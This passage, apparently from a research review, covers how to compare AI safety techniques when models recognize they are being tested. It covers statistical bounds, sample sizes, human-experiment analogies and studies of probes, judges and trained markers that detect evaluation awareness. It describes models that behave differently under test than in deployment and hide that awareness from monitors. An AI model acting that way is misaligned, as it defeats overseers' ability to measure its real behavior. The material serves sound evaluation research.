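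Lee describes an older method by Horowitz and Manski that gives bounds for all episodes, not just the never-aware ones. It replaces every missing outcome with the best or worst possible value. As before, we assume that switching recognition off changes nothing in episodes that were already unaware. If model A had recognized no tests, it would have misbehaved in between 80 and 680 episodes, because its unaware behavior is missing in 600. Model B would have misbehaved in between 120 and 320. The difference in misbehavior rates, A minus B, therefore lies between −24 and +56 percentage points. The width of this range, 80 points, is the sum of the two models' shares of aware episodes.

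### Narrowing the bounds

Lee shows that calculating the bounds separately for groups of cases, then averaging them over the never-aware cases, can narrow the range and never widens it. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) notes that the bounds meet at a single value if the grouping variables explain the outcome perfectly. Scenarios are the natural groups in a safety test.

Suppose half of the scenarios in the example involve email and half involve coding, and monotonicity holds.

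| Scenarios | Unaware under A | Misbehavior under A | Unaware under B | Misbehavior under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 50 | 10 | 300 | 100 |
| Coding | 350 | 70 | 500 | 20 |

The totals are the same as before, but only 50 email episodes are never-aware, so at most 50 of B's 100 cases of misbehavior with email can belong to that group. Adding the 20 coding cases gives at most 70 out of 400, or 17.5%. A's rate is 20%, so the bounds are now +2.5 to +20 points. Both are positive, so B is safer.

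Grouping doesn't always narrow the bounds. In the earlier split of this example into crude and subtle traps, all of B's misbehavior in each kind of scenario could still fall in the never-aware episodes, so the bounds stay at −10 to +20. Grouping raises the lower bound here because B misbehaves most in the scenarios that A almost always recognizes.

Lee's result covers characteristics that are fixed before treatment, so an evaluator can group episodes by the scenario, the wording of the prompt, or a tool failure that the test software introduces at random. Grouping by whether the model became stuck is riskier, even if this happened before the model had a chance to misbehave. The technique may affect which episodes the model gets stuck in, so grouping this way could introduce new selection bias.

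*Partial Identification under Stratified Randomization* (Ferman, Siqueira and Possebom, 2026) found that trimming within small groups is often unstable or biased, and sometimes impossible. It also found that pooled bounds remain valid only if every group has the same share of treated cases. For a safety test, this means running every scenario in the same proportions under A and B. If an evaluator has run extra episodes of some scenarios for only one model, the paper recommends reweighting the episodes and trimming a single overall share.

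### When a model recognizes nearly every test

All of these bounds need some unaware episodes. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, argues formally that tests which a model can recognize don't determine how it behaves elsewhere. The argument makes three assumptions:

- Evaluators observe only a finite set of interactions.
- Models can act on signals that they are being tested.
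- Two possible models exist that behave identically in every interaction the tests cover and differently in others.

The two models then give every possible set of test results the same probability, so no analysis of those results can tell the models apart, even with more runs of the same tests.

The conclusion follows, but mostly because the third assumption already includes the existence of two models that the tests can't tell apart. The second assumption isn't needed, since a model that doesn't use information about whether it is being tested could also behave differently in situations that no test covers. The theorem therefore restates a general limit of finite testing. Santos-Grueiro describes it as a conditional result and doesn't claim that behavioral tests are useless. The theorem doesn't establish how likely ordinary training is to produce a model that behaves well only in tests.

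The paper does show that such a model can exist. Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, to print one label when its instructions indicated an evaluation and another when they indicated deployment. It printed the correct label for every new request under the original instructions. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions, it was correct in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases, and in 1 of the 1,440 cases meant to signal deployment. This switch was trained deliberately and depended heavily on exact wording, so it is weak evidence about whether safety training creates such switches by accident.

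Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much behavior can differ between tests and use:

difference ≤ √(2 × information).

Here the difference is the largest gap between tests and real use in the probability of any kind of action, and the information is how much the model's input reveals about whether it is in a test, measured in natural-log units. If tests and real use are equally common and the only clue is right 75% of the time, misbehavior rates can differ by at most about 51 points. To guarantee a difference of no more than 1 point, the clue must be right no more than about 50.5% of the time. More realistic tests therefore limit how much behavior can differ, but a tight guarantee requires tests that the model can hardly distinguish from real use.

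Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers models that recognize nearly every test but not quite all. Let ε be the share of tests that a model takes for real use, δ the share of real use that it takes for real, L the difference in misbehavior between those two states of belief, and m the number of test runs. Srivastava compares a safe model with one that misbehaves only when it believes the situation is real. For at least one of the two, any estimate of misbehavior in use has an average error of at least

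(δ × L / 4) × (1 − ε)^m.

If the unsafe model misses one test in 1,000, always recognizes real use, and misbehaves 18 percentage points more often when it believes it is in real use, the error is at least 3.9 points after 150 runs. After 3,000 runs, the minimum error drops to 0.2 points, because the model has probably missed at least one test by then. For model A, which misses 40% of tests, the minimum is negligible after a dozen runs. This limit therefore matters only for models that almost never miss a test, and more runs overcome it if the missed tests resemble real use.

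### Tipping points

When the bounds on the difference between two techniques include both positive and negative values, the evaluator can use a tipping-point analysis to find what would reverse the ranking. The evaluator varies one doubtful assumption until the techniques tie, then judges whether that value is plausible.

The first doubtful assumption is that the measure catches all awareness. In the example, the unaware-only rates favor B, with 15% compared with A's 20%. If a share c of the unflagged episodes were really aware, and the model misbehaved in a share r₁ of them, the true unaware rate would be

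r₀ = r₁ + (measured rate − r₁) / (1 − c).

With r₁ at 2%, B's true rate reaches A's 20% when c is 28%. B would then have been silently aware in 222 of its 800 unflagged episodes, and the measure would have caught only 47% of B's aware episodes but all of A's. If 10% of A's unflagged episodes were also aware, A's true rate would rise to 22%, and B would match it when c is 35%. A measure that is equally sensitive for both models can't reverse this ranking, because it misses more of A's aware episodes than B's. The ranking is in doubt only if technique B causes the measure to miss a much larger share of aware episodes than technique A does.

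The same method applies to OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, in which Astra drew about 57% fewer severity-3 flags on tasks where neither model voiced awareness. The calculation assumes that Sol was never silently aware, that Astra never drew a severity-3 flag when silently aware, and that the tasks on which Astra was silently aware were otherwise typical. Under these assumptions, the two models would have the same flag rate when unaware if Astra had been silently aware on about 57% of the tasks where neither model voiced awareness, far more than the 9.6% of tasks on which Astra voiced it.

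This result is less secure because the full comparison rests on only 107 flags. If the flags are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 69% fewer flags for Astra. With a similar interval for the restricted comparison, silent awareness on about 30% of tasks could be enough for a tie. Such a gap between silent and voiced awareness is possible, given AISI's results for Claude Opus 4.6.

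The second doubtful assumption is that the aware episodes would have gone like the unaware ones if the model hadn't recognized the test. Let k be the would-be misbehavior rate in aware episodes divided by the rate in unaware ones. If no model recognized any test, the rates would be

A: 20% × (0.4 + 0.6k)

B: 15% × (0.8 + 0.2k).

These are equal when k is 0.44. B is safer if the aware episodes would have produced more than 44% as much misbehavior as the unaware ones, and A is safer if they would have produced less.

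The value of k can also differ between the models. In the version with crude and subtle traps, it is 0.5 for A and 0.67 for B, which produces a tie. An evaluator can estimate k for each model by applying its unaware rates to the mix of scenarios that model recognized. This estimate doesn't capture any link between awareness and behavior within a scenario, so the evaluator should use a range of values around it.

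### How many episodes a comparison needs

Even without selection or measurement error, a comparison of unaware episodes needs enough of them. Power is the chance that a study will detect a difference that really exists. To detect a difference between 20% and 15% with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, each technique needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.05² ≈ 900 unaware episodes.

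The original example falls short of this. With 400 unaware episodes for A and 800 for B, the 95% interval for the 5-point difference runs from 0.4 to 9.6 points, and the power is only about 56%.

Filtering multiplies the number of runs needed. If the measure flags half of the episodes, each technique needs about 1,800 runs. If it flags 83.7%, a figure from one of the comparisons with deployment discussed later, each technique needs about 5,500. Rarer misbehavior requires even more runs. Detecting a difference between misbehavior rates of 2% and 1% takes about 2,300 unaware episodes for each technique, or 14,200 runs if 83.7% of episodes are flagged.

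Missed awareness also increases the required sample size because it makes the measured difference smaller. If the measure caught 90% of aware episodes in the example, the difference would shrink from 5 points to about 3, and the evaluator would need about 2,400 unflagged episodes per technique instead of 900.

More episodes make the estimates of the bounds more precise but don't bring the bounds themselves closer together. If we assume monotonicity and run 1,000 episodes per technique, sampling error widens the range of −10 to +20 points to about −17 to +24. A million episodes would remove almost all of this widening but leave the original range.

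These calculations treat every episode as independent, but repeated runs of one scenario tend to end alike. Running both techniques on the same scenarios removes the variation the techniques share, but the difference between them can still vary from one scenario to the next. Suppose the true difference averages 5 points across scenarios, with a standard deviation of 15 points. With 30 scenarios, the standard error can't fall below 15 / √30, or 2.7 points, however many times the evaluator runs each one. Detecting the 5-point average difference with 80% power would take about 71 scenarios, even with unlimited runs of each. The 11 environments in *Propensity Inference* would leave a standard error of at least 4.5 points.

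This applies when the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about scenarios beyond those tested. If the conclusion concerns only the tested scenarios, the usual formulas can instead overstate the uncertainty. Ferman and colleagues show this for trimming bounds in experiments that treat a fixed share of each group.

Filtering can worsen clustering by leaving most unaware episodes in a few scenarios. An evaluator with 900 unaware episodes may have only ten scenarios that contribute more than a handful of them.

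### Choosing the awareness threshold

An evaluator who sets the awareness threshold after seeing the results can sometimes decide which technique wins. The next table applies the invented error rates from the earlier four-point scale to both models in the original example.

| Lowest score counted as aware | Unaware-only rate, A | Unaware-only rate, B | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weak awareness) | 17.2% | 14.6% | B |
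| 2 (explicit awareness) | 12.3% | 13.6% | A |
| 3 (adapts its strategy) | 9.7% | 12.6% | A |

The ranking depends on the threshold for awareness, and an evaluator who expects technique A to be safer could easily find reasons to count only explicit statements.

Trying several thresholds also increases the chance of a false positive. If two techniques were equal at every threshold, testing three thresholds at the 5% level could produce a significant difference up to 15% of the time. To avoid this, the evaluator can choose the threshold on a separate set of episodes, record it before comparing the techniques, and treat the results at other thresholds as a check.

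### What to report

Given these problems, a report that compares techniques by awareness should include the following:

- The number of episodes in each combination of awareness score and behavior, for each technique and scenario. Readers can then calculate other weightings and check whether awareness differs by scenario.
- The raw misbehavior rate beside every conditioned rate, with a statement of which episodes each one describes.
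- The awareness measure and the threshold, which the evaluator should fix before comparing the techniques, along with the results at other thresholds.
- The measure's sensitivity and specificity for each technique, separately for good and bad behavior. The report should say which of these figures the evaluator measured and which, such as sensitivity to silent awareness, are assumptions.
- Bounds on the difference with and without monotonicity, the tipping points for missed awareness and for k, and confidence intervals that take the number of scenarios into account.

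## What the same kind of filtering did in other research

Bounds show how much selection could bias a comparison of unaware episodes. Some evidence of how much such filters distort results in practice comes from two other fields. Experimenters often drop participants who weren't paying attention or who saw through the study, and some evaluators of language models' reasoning score only the problems the model solved. In both fields, a few researchers kept the cases others would have dropped and looked at what difference the filter made.

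### Experiments with people

Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, reviewed 75 experimental studies published in three leading political science journals between 2012 and 2014. In 35 of them (47%), the researchers conditioned on a variable that the treatment could have affected. Sixteen studies controlled for such a variable in a statistical model, 11 dropped or selected cases based on one, and 8 did both. In nine studies, the study's own results showed that the treatment had affected the variable.

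Montgomery and colleagues list being suspicious or guessing the study's purpose among the common reasons for dropping participants. This is the closest human counterpart to evaluation awareness. Suppose an experiment tests whether a staged insult makes people less generous, and the insult has no effect. Skeptics, who make up 30% of the participants, give $2 whether or not they are insulted, and everyone else gives $4. Only the skeptics in the insulted group become suspicious, because they realize the insult is staged and the control group isn't insulted at all. If the experimenter drops everyone who was suspicious, the insulted group gives $4.00 on average and the control group gives $3.40, so the insult seems to make people more generous.

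Montgomery and colleagues demonstrated the problem using a different filter, in an experiment on 1,234 people recruited online. Everyone read a short biography of Allison Eid, a judge on Colorado's supreme court. A randomly chosen group also read that Donald Trump had named her as a possible nominee to the US Supreme Court. Participants, most of them Democrats, then rated on a four-point scale how likely they would be to vote to keep her in office. The endorsement lowered the average rating by 0.21 points.

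The researchers then split participants by how close they placed Eid's politics to their own. The endorsement appeared to raise her rating by 0.26 points among the 504 who placed her within one point of themselves on a seven-point scale, and to lower it by 0.46 points among the other 674. When the researchers controlled for this distance in a regression, the overall effect shrank to 0.06 points and was no longer statistically significant.

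The effect could differ between subgroups without any bias, because conservatives may really have welcomed the endorsement. The evidence of bias is that the endorsement changed who was in each subgroup. Hearing about Trump made participants place Eid about one point further to the right, so the people who felt close to her were more conservative in the endorsement group than in the control group. Their own politics averaged 4.6 on the seven-point scale, compared with 3.7 in the control group. They had all stated their politics before reading the biography, so the endorsement can't have changed those answers. Within that subgroup, the study was comparing conservatives who had heard about the endorsement with moderates who hadn't. A comparison of unaware episodes is biased in the same way when a technique changes which scenarios a model finds unsuspicious.

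Montgomery and colleagues also reanalyzed a laboratory game by Dickson, Gordon and Huber (2015), in which citizens paid into a common fund and an authority could punish those who didn't. The original analysis excluded cases in which the authority punished someone who had paid while someone else had not. The treatments affected how often this happened, even though excluding these cases looks like a sensible way to remove players who misunderstood the game. One treatment paid the authority from the penalties it collected instead of paying it a fixed wage. Without exclusions, this treatment's estimated effect on citizens' support for the authority was −1.06 when citizens could see everyone's actions and −0.37 when they couldn't. The exclusions shrank the first estimate to −0.66 and roughly doubled the second to −0.79, though the standard errors range from 0.35 to 0.57, so chance may explain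 some of the change.

### Participants who fail a check

A manipulation check is a question asked after the treatment to test whether participants took it in. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, confirmed that 59 articles and 36 dissertations had dropped people for failing such a check or a similar one. To find out what effect dropping people has, they repeated a 2013 survey experiment by Press, Sagan and Valentino with 2,733 participants and kept the answers of those who failed.

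Participants read an article about a possible strike on a terrorist group's nuclear weapons laboratory. In the three main versions, a nuclear strike was 90% effective, while a conventional strike was 90%, 70% or 45% effective. For the check, participants chose whether the article had described nuclear weapons as equally, moderately more or much more effective. When the original researchers dropped everyone who answered wrongly, support for a nuclear strike rose with each drop in the conventional strike's effectiveness. When Aronow and colleagues included everyone, support was practically the same in the 70% and 45% versions.

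The difference arose because the check removed people who had seen a moderate decline in the effectiveness of conventional weapons as a large one. The check counted this as a mistake, but whether 20 percentage points is a lot is partly a matter of opinion, and people who think it is have more reason to prefer the nuclear option. The filter therefore removed people partly for the attitude the survey was meant to measure. An awareness judge that treats unusual caution as a sign of suspicion makes a similar error.

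Filtering can bias a comparison even when failure rates are similar, because different kinds of people may fail in each version. In the 90% version, 6.4% of participants failed the check, and 24.9% of them were women. In the 45% version, 7.5% failed, and 63.7% of them were women. The two groups who failed also differed in party, religion, region and race. If the five versions in the full experiment had about equal numbers of readers, only 35 to 40 people failed in each of these two, but a gender difference this large is still unlikely to be chance.

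Aronow and colleagues prove the point with an invented example that is easy to adapt to awareness. Suppose only model A can recognize a third of the episodes as tests, only model B can recognize another third, and neither can recognize the rest. When unaware, both models misbehave in every episode of the first kind and in no others. Each model recognizes a third of the tests, and the techniques don't affect unaware behavior. Yet the misbehavior rate among unaware episodes is 0% for A and 50% for B.

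The study also calculated bounds for people who would have passed the check whichever version they read. The bounds for all the versions overlapped, so the data couldn't fully separate them. One reason is that different people could fail the check in each version, so in the worst case the failure rates add up. The same problem can arise when comparing many AI safety techniques at once. If ten techniques each produce a model that recognizes 10% of tests, each model could recognize a different 10%, leaving no episode that all ten miss. With only two of these techniques, at least 80% of episodes are never-aware.

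### Errors in the checks

Attention checks misclassify people, just as awareness measures misclassify episodes. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (Nakamura and Imai, 2026) reanalyzed an experiment in which 376 people read an article about a planned Ku Klux Klan rally. The article stressed either free speech or public safety. Four attention checks told participants which answers to choose, and 69% to 81% passed each one. Results on different checks correlated only modestly, at 0.41 to 0.47.

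| Participants included | Effect of the public safety version on support for allowing the rally |
|---|---|
| Everyone | −35.9 points |
| Those who passed the check just before the article | −41.1 points |
| Those who passed all four checks | −39.7 points |
| Attentive participants, after correcting for errors in the checks | −47.9 points |

If the correction is right, filtering recovered less than half of the effect that inattention had hidden, and requiring four passes instead of one didn't help. But the 95% intervals for the first and last rows overlap, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Strict filters can also discard many of the people they are meant to keep. In another experiment that Nakamura and Imai reanalyzed, about 82% of participants passed each of three comprehension questions about spotting false news, but only 66% passed all three, which was lower than the estimated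 share who had taken in the advice.

The correction uses three checks whose errors are independent, much like the method by Egami and Shin described earlier. It divides the effect among all participants by the estimated share who were attentive, about 75% in the rally experiment. This assumes that the article had no effect on inattentive people, which is plausible for an article they didn't read. The equivalent assumption for awareness is that a technique has no effect in episodes where the model recognizes the test. That is false for a technique that makes the model recognize more tests, because the technique changes behavior in the episodes where it causes that recognition.

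### How far the human evidence applies

The experiments with people have the same causal structure as a safety comparison. They are good evidence that the bias is real and can go in either direction, but they don't show how large it is for language models.

The usual remedies don't transfer as well to safety tests. Montgomery et al. and Aronow et al. both recommend comparing everyone who received each treatment, whether or not they passed a check. In a safety test, this means going back to raw misbehavior rates, which don't measure what the evaluator was filtering to find out.

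The other remedy is to check attention before the treatment can affect it. Blackwell and his coauthors point out that questions asked before a treatment can influence how people respond to it, and asking a model beforehand whether it is in a test could likewise make it suspicious. Checking beforehand also suits attention better than evaluation awareness, because attention is partly a habit that people bring to a study, while evaluation awareness is a reaction to a particular test by a model that the technique has already changed.

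A closer equivalent would be to use a third model, which neither technique has been applied to, to measure how recognizable each scenario is, and keep only the scenarios that this model rarely recognizes. Neither technique could then affect which scenarios remain, so the filter would not make the comparison unfair. But models A and B might still recognize some of the remaining scenarios, and at different rates.

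### Scoring only the problems a model solved

Studies of chain-of-thought faithfulness examine whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Some score only the problems the model answered correctly. Pan and Pan built a test in which every problem has a score, so they could compare the filtered result with the result for all problems.

Each problem was a short series of integer calculations in which later steps used the results of earlier ones. The filter kept or dropped each problem based on the model's answer to the original version. In a separate run, the researchers replaced one intermediate result with a new value and asked the model again. A program calculated the new correct answer, and the model passed if it gave the same one. A model that had relied on a hint about the original answer instead of the steps would fail. The program could grade the edited problem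 even if the model had got the original wrong.

| Model | Problems | Originals solved | Pass rate, all problems | Pass rate, solved problems only | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 79.0% | 44.0% | 45.6% | 1.6 (−3.4 to 6.6) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 200 | 66.5% | 55.5% | 57.9% | 2.4 (−2.6 to 7.2) |
| GLM-5.3 | 1,000 | 51.5% | 50.7% | 58.1% | 7.4 (4.3 to 10.4) |
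| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 300 | 48.3% | 52.7% | 58.6% | 6.0 (0.2 to 11.8) |

The filter raised the score of all four models, although the intervals for two of the increases include zero. GLM-5.3 passed the edited version of 299 of the 515 problems it had solved, but only 208 of the 485 it hadn't. Across the four models, the odds of passing were 1.70 times as high for solved problems as for unsolved ones. Most of this evidence comes from GLM-5.3. Without that model, the association is weaker but still statistically significant (p = 0.025).

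Comparisons between models depend on how much the gaps differ. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has the highest pass rate on all problems but only the third highest on solved ones. It leads GLM-5.3 by 4.8 points on all problems and trails it slightly on solved ones, though the samples are too small to be confident of either figure. Pan and Pan produced a much clearer reversal in a simulation, where a model with a true score of 45% had a filtered score of 50%, and one with a true score of 70% had a filtered score of 31%. This required the extreme assumption that a model relying on its written reasoning, without any shortcut to the answer, is right only once in a thousand times. Under that assumption, 40.6% of about 40,000 hypothetical models wrongly overtook a more faithful one. When the chance of being right was 10%, only three models did.

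Difficulty could explain the gap, because a model may be less likely both to solve a hard problem and to pass its edited version. Pan and Pan grouped the problems by the number of operations that could be edited, from 1 to 11. Differences between these groups accounted for 42.8% of the gap for GLM-5.3 and 21.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The DeepSeek-V4-Flash figure is very uncertain, with an interval from −39% to 112%. The GLM-5.3 figure depends on the choice of measure, since grouping the problems by how far the edit moved the correct answer gave 26.6% instead. The number of operations is also a crude measure of difficulty, as GLM-5.3 passed 55% of the problems with 11 operations but only 32% of those with 7.

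Reweighting GLM-5.3's solved problems to match the full set's mix of operation counts removed only 23% to 34% of the gap. Problems with the same number of operations can still differ in many ways. Similarly, correcting an unaware-only rate using broad categories, such as email and coding scenarios, might leave most of the bias in place, and stratifying by the exact scenario should do better.

The gap may be a different size for awareness. All four results come from arithmetic, and the model solved the original and edited problems in separate runs. But awareness and misbehavior occur in the same episode and can influence each other, which could make the bias larger or smaller.

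The solution doesn't carry over to evaluation awareness either. Pan and Pan advise evaluators to score every problem whenever they can, which removes the selection entirely. But when a model is aware in an episode, evaluators can't observe how it would have behaved unaware.

Coppock (2019) describes an experiment on people with the same gap in its data. Researchers emailed election officials to ask about voter ID laws, using names that sounded either Latino or non-Latino white. Officials answered 64.8% of the emails with Latino names and 70.5% of the others. The researchers then compared how friendly the replies were, which they could measure only for officials who answered. Even if every official who would answer a Latino name would also answer a white one, about 8% of the replies to white names came from officials who would have ignored a Latino name.

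## Tests of how well awareness can be measured

Correcting for missed and false flags requires knowing the awareness measure's error rates. Nobody can directly check whether a model recognized an evaluation, so researchers have tested the measures indirectly. Some compare several measures on the same models. Others train a model to reveal through a harmless habit whether it believes it is being evaluated, then check whether other measures detect that belief.

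### Probes and judges on the same prompts

Heidari and colleagues applied a probe and a judge to six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They first tested whether the probe could tell 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, from 100 prompts that real users had sent to a chatbot. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a random MASK prompt as more test-like than a random user prompt. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The probe scored above 0.7 at its best layer in all six models, while random directions scored near 0.5.

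That is low for correcting safety results. If the scores of aware and unaware episodes form two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.7 corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of about 64% each. With this accuracy, the unaware-only rates in the original comparison would be 11.8% for model A and 13.4% for model B, so A would look safer although its true rate is 5 points higher. The probe may be even less accurate at detecting awareness, because this experiment tested only whether it could separate two collections of prompts, which also differ in topic, style and length.

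The judge, GPT-5.4, scored three outputs for each of 1,000 MASK prompts. The share of outputs with a nonzero score ranged from 0.2% for Nemotron to 6.1% for Olmo3-32B. The probe predicted poorly which prompts would get nonzero scores. The rank correlation between probe and judge scores stayed below 0.19 at every layer of every model, and in four of the six models its peak was lower than the correlation random directions reached.

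The correlations are low partly because flags are rare. When a judge flags 5% of outputs, even a probe that ranked every flagged output above all the others would reach a correlation of only about 0.38. The highest value, 0.188 for Qwen3-32B, is about half of that, but a random direction reached 0.134 in the same model. Adding the probe's direction to the activations raised the judge's average score by 0.2 to 1.5 points in three models, so the direction is somewhat connected to talk of testing. Still, filtering by this probe would keep largely different episodes than filtering by this judge.

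### Measures that rank models differently

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared six measures across 37 open models. For three of the measures, they asked each model whether a transcript came from a test, repeated this with prompt format controlled, and used probes. The others recorded how much rewording or a change of framing altered a model's answers. Only one of the 15 correlations between pairs of measures was statistically significant. Models that were better at recognizing test transcripts changed their behavior less when a harmful request was framed differently.

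With 32 to 36 models in each comparison, the study could easily have missed a correlation of 0.3. But recognizing transcripts correlated slightly negatively with the probe score (−0.11) and with recognition under controlled formatting (−0.18), and both 95% intervals extend only to about +0.2, so a strong positive link is unlikely. If an evaluator matches two models on one of these measures, they may still differ widely on another.

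Formatting accounts for some of the disagreement. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.714 on ordinary chat transcripts, compared with 0.819 for people. When the researchers varied benchmark formatting independently of whether a prompt came from a test, the best score was 0.622, and Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508 because it had classified almost anything in benchmark format as a test. Conditioning on such answers would partly mean conditioning on format. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raised the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family, so further training can change this measure as well as behavior.

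Answers to direct questions also depend on the wording. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) asks 20 closed questions about each transcript and uses the share of answers that call it an evaluation as the score, which makes the score less dependent on any one wording. The paper drops an existing question that assumed real requests always come from people, because it mislabeled traffic from automated systems. It also adds three questions that don't mention evaluation, in case the word itself prompts a guess.

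Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, treat unprompted remarks as a lower bound on awareness and prompted recognition as probably closer to an upper bound. They showed models pairs of transcripts, one from an automated audit and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. GPT-5.5 chose the audit in only 1% of pairs, although it rarely mentioned being tested during the audits. Comparing two transcripts side by side is easier than noticing a test while working, so the true rate of awareness could be far below the upper bound. For GPT-5.5, the bounds are so far apart that a judge reading its remarks could be detecting almost any share of the cases in which the model is aware of being tested.

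### Verbalization during training

Heidari and colleagues scored checkpoints from four stages of training for both sizes of Olmo3. They also had GPT-5.4 score the same outputs from 0 to 100 using a second, looser judge prompt that defined only the two ends of the scale. The table shows the share of outputs with a score above zero.

| Training stage | 7B, strict judge | 7B, loose judge | 32B, strict judge | 32B, loose judge |
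|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 0.5% | 9.2% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| After example answers | 3.7% | 66.8% | 3.4% | 63.9% |
| After preference training | 2.5% | 58.4% | 3.8% | 56.7% |
| Final reasoning model | 3.2% | 57.6% | 6.1% | 59.8% |

According to the strict judge, the 32B model voiced awareness about 60% more often in its final version than after preference training. The probe's direction and its ability to separate test prompts from real ones hardly changed between these stages. If both versions recognized tests equally often, training alone raised the judge's sensitivity by about 60%. That would be differential error between two versions of one model, a pairing that safety comparisons often involve. But the final version may have recognized more tests, since a stable probe direction doesn't prove that the rate of recognition stayed the same.

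Bharadwaj and Kirk reported that awareness in OLMo-3 dropped after preference training. The same drop appears here in the 7B model, but the strict judge did not find it in the 32B model. Between the second stage and the last, awareness in the 32B model rose according to the strict judge but fell according to the loose one. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a technique will have the same effect on verbalization in a larger model or under another rubric.

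### Models trained to reveal awareness

A planted marker is a habit that researchers train into a model to reveal when it believes it is being tested. UK AISI used a version of Llama 3.3 Nemotron that other researchers had trained on invented documents. According to these documents, evaluators like Python code with type hints, which are optional notes on what kind of data a variable holds, while ordinary users prefer simpler code. If the model adds more type hints when it is told in a prompt that it is being evaluated, its belief that it is being tested has affected its code, whether or not it mentions the evaluation.

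With reasoning switched on, the model used type hints in about 70% of responses when told it was being evaluated and 12% when told it was in real use. Nearly all of the increase came in responses that mentioned the evaluation. When the researchers told the model to answer without reasoning, the figures were about 25% and 11%, and it almost never mentioned the evaluation. A judge looking for such remarks would therefore have caught nearly all of the effect with reasoning on and almost none with it off.

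The result with reasoning overstates how well a filter on verbalized awareness works. When a response mentioned the evaluation, UK AISI had the model answer again, up to 20 times, until a response didn't mention it. About half of the replacements still had type hints, compared with a baseline of about 10%. This resampling is a form of filtering, so an unaware-only rate would count episodes like these replacements. Even if the model adds type hints every time the belief that it is being evaluated affects it, that belief must have affected at least (50 − 10) / (100 − 10), or 44%, of the replacements. If a model misbehaves in 20% of unaware episodes and 2% of aware ones, and 44% of the episodes counted as unaware are actually aware, the unaware-only rate falls from 20% to 12%.

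Both results can be true if most responses mention the evaluation. For example, if 80 out of 100 did and 10 of the other 20 had type hints, responses with type hints but no mention of the evaluation would be rare overall but make up half of what the filter keeps. UK AISI suggests that some of these type hints result from reasoning that never mentions evaluation, such as a thought about professional coding standards. The experiment was small and mainly used one model. Its prompts stated outright whether the model was under evaluation, and small changes to them weakened the effect considerably.

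The marker-printing model described earlier, from *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, has to infer for itself whether it is being tested. Its marker is a section sign (§), which it first learned to print from about 164,000 invented documents about a fictional family of models. To check the marker, the team told the model that it was not being evaluated, and the sign appeared in fewer than 1% of responses on every benchmark where they tried this. When they told it that it was being evaluated, the rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 5.0% to 94.3%, while the model mentioned testing about as rarely as before.

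Measured against this marker, the judge caught about one aware episode in six on MMLU and did about as badly on the two other benchmarks where the marker was most common. On HarmBench with the announcement, it would have caught around 1% or fewer. Ordinary training may never reduce sensitivity that much, since these researchers deliberately suppressed remarks showing awareness.

The team also tested whether methods that read activations could predict the marker before it appeared. They tried ten probes, a "Jacobian lens" that translates activations into the words they make more likely, and an "activation oracle", a copy of the original model trained to answer questions about activations. The best versions of each reached median AUROCs of 0.66, 0.72 and 0.63 respectively across four benchmarks. The team chose these versions by their results on the same benchmarks, so the methods would probably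 do worse on new data. A probe built the same way as Heidari and colleagues' had a median of 0.49, no better than guessing. It scored 0.93 on one benchmark, but there the opening word of the prompt alone predicted the marker with an AUROC of 0.97.

The marker also misses some kinds of awareness. It tended to appear on prompts where the original model had remarked on a test-like question (a rank correlation of 0.42), but not where the original model had suspected the user of testing it (−0.09). In two sets of agent tasks, the marker appeared in at most 0.2% of runs, and announcing an evaluation raised this only to 6.3% and 0.4%, respectively. The habit of producing the marker evidently didn't carry over to tool use, so the marker is of little use for measuring awareness in the scenarios that many safety tests use.

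### Silent awareness without a marker

*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, found that most open models almost never verbalized awareness when acting as agents in scenarios that tempt them to do harm. The researchers also took a model trained to behave differently in tests and pushed its activations along a direction associated with recognizing the situation. The model showed more of its test behavior without a matching increase in remarks about testing. This shows that a model can be aware of a test without saying so, but it doesn't show how common this is in models without such training.

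The same paper found that probe directions may not transfer between models. The researchers tried four methods of building a direction on Kimi K2.5, all taken from the system cards of Claude models. Only the method that contrasted fiction with reality worked, and the direction it produced changed harmfulness along with awareness. If a probe built on such a direction also responds to harmful intent, its errors would depend on the model's behavior.

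The logit-based score introduced earlier, which uses the probability that Kimi K2.5 will write "The user might be testing", falls between a judge and a probe. With one run per prompt, it separated safety-test prompts from real ones with an AUROC of 0.79. The share of runs containing a remark about testing reached only 0.75 with 100 runs per prompt. Leaving out the runs with such remarks hardly changed the score's accuracy, so the score contains information that a judge reading the remaining runs would miss. But it works only if suspicion makes the model more likely to write the sentence, and training that discourages such remarks would probably lower the score too.

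A technique might also improve test results without producing any flags. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites a 2026 study by Deckenbach and colleagues, *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer*, for the finding that knowledge about evaluations acquired in training may make models safer even when they voice no awareness. The absence of remarks doesn't show whether the models recognized the test without saying so or whether the improvement is real and would persist in deployment.

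### What different judges count

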